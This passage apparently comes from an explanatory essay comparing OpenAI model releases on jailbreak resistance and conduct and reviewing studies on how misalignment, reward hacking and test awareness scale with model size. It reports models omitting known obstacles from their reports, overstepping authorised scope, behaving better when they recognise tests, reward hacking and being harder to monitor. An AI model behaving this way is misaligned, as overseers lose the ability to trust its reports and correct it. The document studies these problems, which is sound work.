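| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | much better against jailbreaks | better at respecting restrictions and staying within scope |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra | not reported | worse on honesty and scope, better on laziness |
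| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | worse against jailbreaks until OpenAI adjusted the model, much better against extraction of its reasoning | similar on most tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports |

In the first step, robustness and conduct improved together. According to OpenAI, the gain in jailbreak resistance also held over longer sequences of actions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's tests the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. In the step to GPT-6.2, jailbreak resistance got worse while most conduct scores stayed level. Three releases from one company can't establish a correlation, but they show that a developer can't infer good conduct from jailbreak resistance.

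There is also little reason to expect a close link between resisting jailbreaks and staying within scope. Resisting a jailbreak mostly means recognising a forbidden request in disguise, while staying within scope means noticing, partway through a legitimate job, that the next step needs permission. Training on one gives a model few examples of the other. Resistance to prompt injection may be more closely linked to staying within scope, since a model that keeps track of whose instructions count should do better at both.

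OpenAI publicly said that its effort on a model had not been enough, which developers rarely do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 followed nearly two months later. If the two models were equally capable and OpenAI judged both by the same standard, the required effort would lie between what it put into each. But OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems during that time, so the two months don't measure the additional work.

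thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of OpenAI's test results, draws a conclusion about the trend. Tests become more misleading as models improve and the challenge grows, so on this view similar alignment scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. The argument has the same logic as the harm-adjusted target, because an agent that oversteps equally often but can do more damage poses a greater risk. One could reply that level scores on the same tests show no decline, and that OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and containment at the same time. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. That weakens the reply, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use.

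### Misaligned behaviour by model size

A few experiments have measured how misaligned behaviour changes with model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave more generally. The researchers trained 13 models to write insecure code and measured how much their overall alignment worsened. Alignment tended to worsen more in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, but because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.89.

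Models with more than 200 billion parameters account for most of that correlation. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, got worse by 3.74 points on the study's scale, while models with 4 and 8 billion barely changed. An earlier study by Dickson and others, of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, found no significant trend. Anyone who extrapolated from those smaller models would have expected almost no problem at 671 billion. Smooth results within a tested range can't rule out a jump outside it, and this may be such a jump.

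The rise may also have been gradual, but the test was too coarse to detect it in small models. When Chua and others used medical data, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 showed misalignment about 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 9 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version. On that measure, the increase began far below 200 billion parameters. The 13 models also came from different companies and differed in more than size. A developer can lower the chance of a surprise by using tests that can detect small changes in small models, although no such test can rule out a change that begins only at larger sizes.

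*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) avoids mixing models from different companies by testing six sizes of one family, Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models repeatedly learned from their own responses to harmful requests, which they produced with the word "Excellent" added to the prompt as a cue. The larger the model, the more its misalignment rose. In the largest, it increased by 64 and 65 percent on two tests of harmful answers, close to the maximum. Part of the trend arises because the small models already complied with many harmful requests and had less room to get worse. The researchers also offer a more direct explanation, that a cue in the prompt changes a larger model's output more. Anil and colleagues reported something similar for some many-shot attacks.

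The effect of a safety method can reverse as models get larger. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model on labels it generated itself. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, 58 percent of runs reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. At 70 billion parameters, none of the ten runs reduced it, and it rose by 23 percent on average. The opposite happened with emergent misalignment, which 61 percent of runs reduced in the smaller models and all ten runs reduced at 70 billion.

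Ten runs on two closely related models are a small sample. But if the reversal is real, the formula for required effort would not apply to reward hacking in the larger models, because s would be negative and more of the same training would take the developer further from its target. A requirement curve fitted to the smaller models would not show this.

Some problems seem to get easier as models get larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a study of over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on an imperfect measure of quality while getting worse at what the measure was meant to capture. A model with 6.9 billion parameters did this less than one with 1 billion. The paper notes that none of the studies it cites on the behaviour that worries people most, such as deception and scheming, varied model size under controlled conditions. Those studies show that such behaviour occurs,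 but not how it changes with model size.

The kind of error may also change with model size. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates bias, the part of a model's error that is the same on every attempt, from variance, the part that differs between attempts. In a synthetic task, larger models reduced bias much more than variance, especially over longer sequences. In an invented example, bias falls from 8 units of error to 1 and variance from 2 to 1. Total error drops from 10 to 2, but variance's share of it rises from 20 to 50 percent. Results in the paper's other tests were noisier.

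The mixture of erratic and consistent errors affects how much safety effort a model needs. A developer can catch many erratic errors by running a task several times and comparing the results, though the cost grows with the number of runs. Repetition won't reveal an obstacle that the model leaves out of its report every time.
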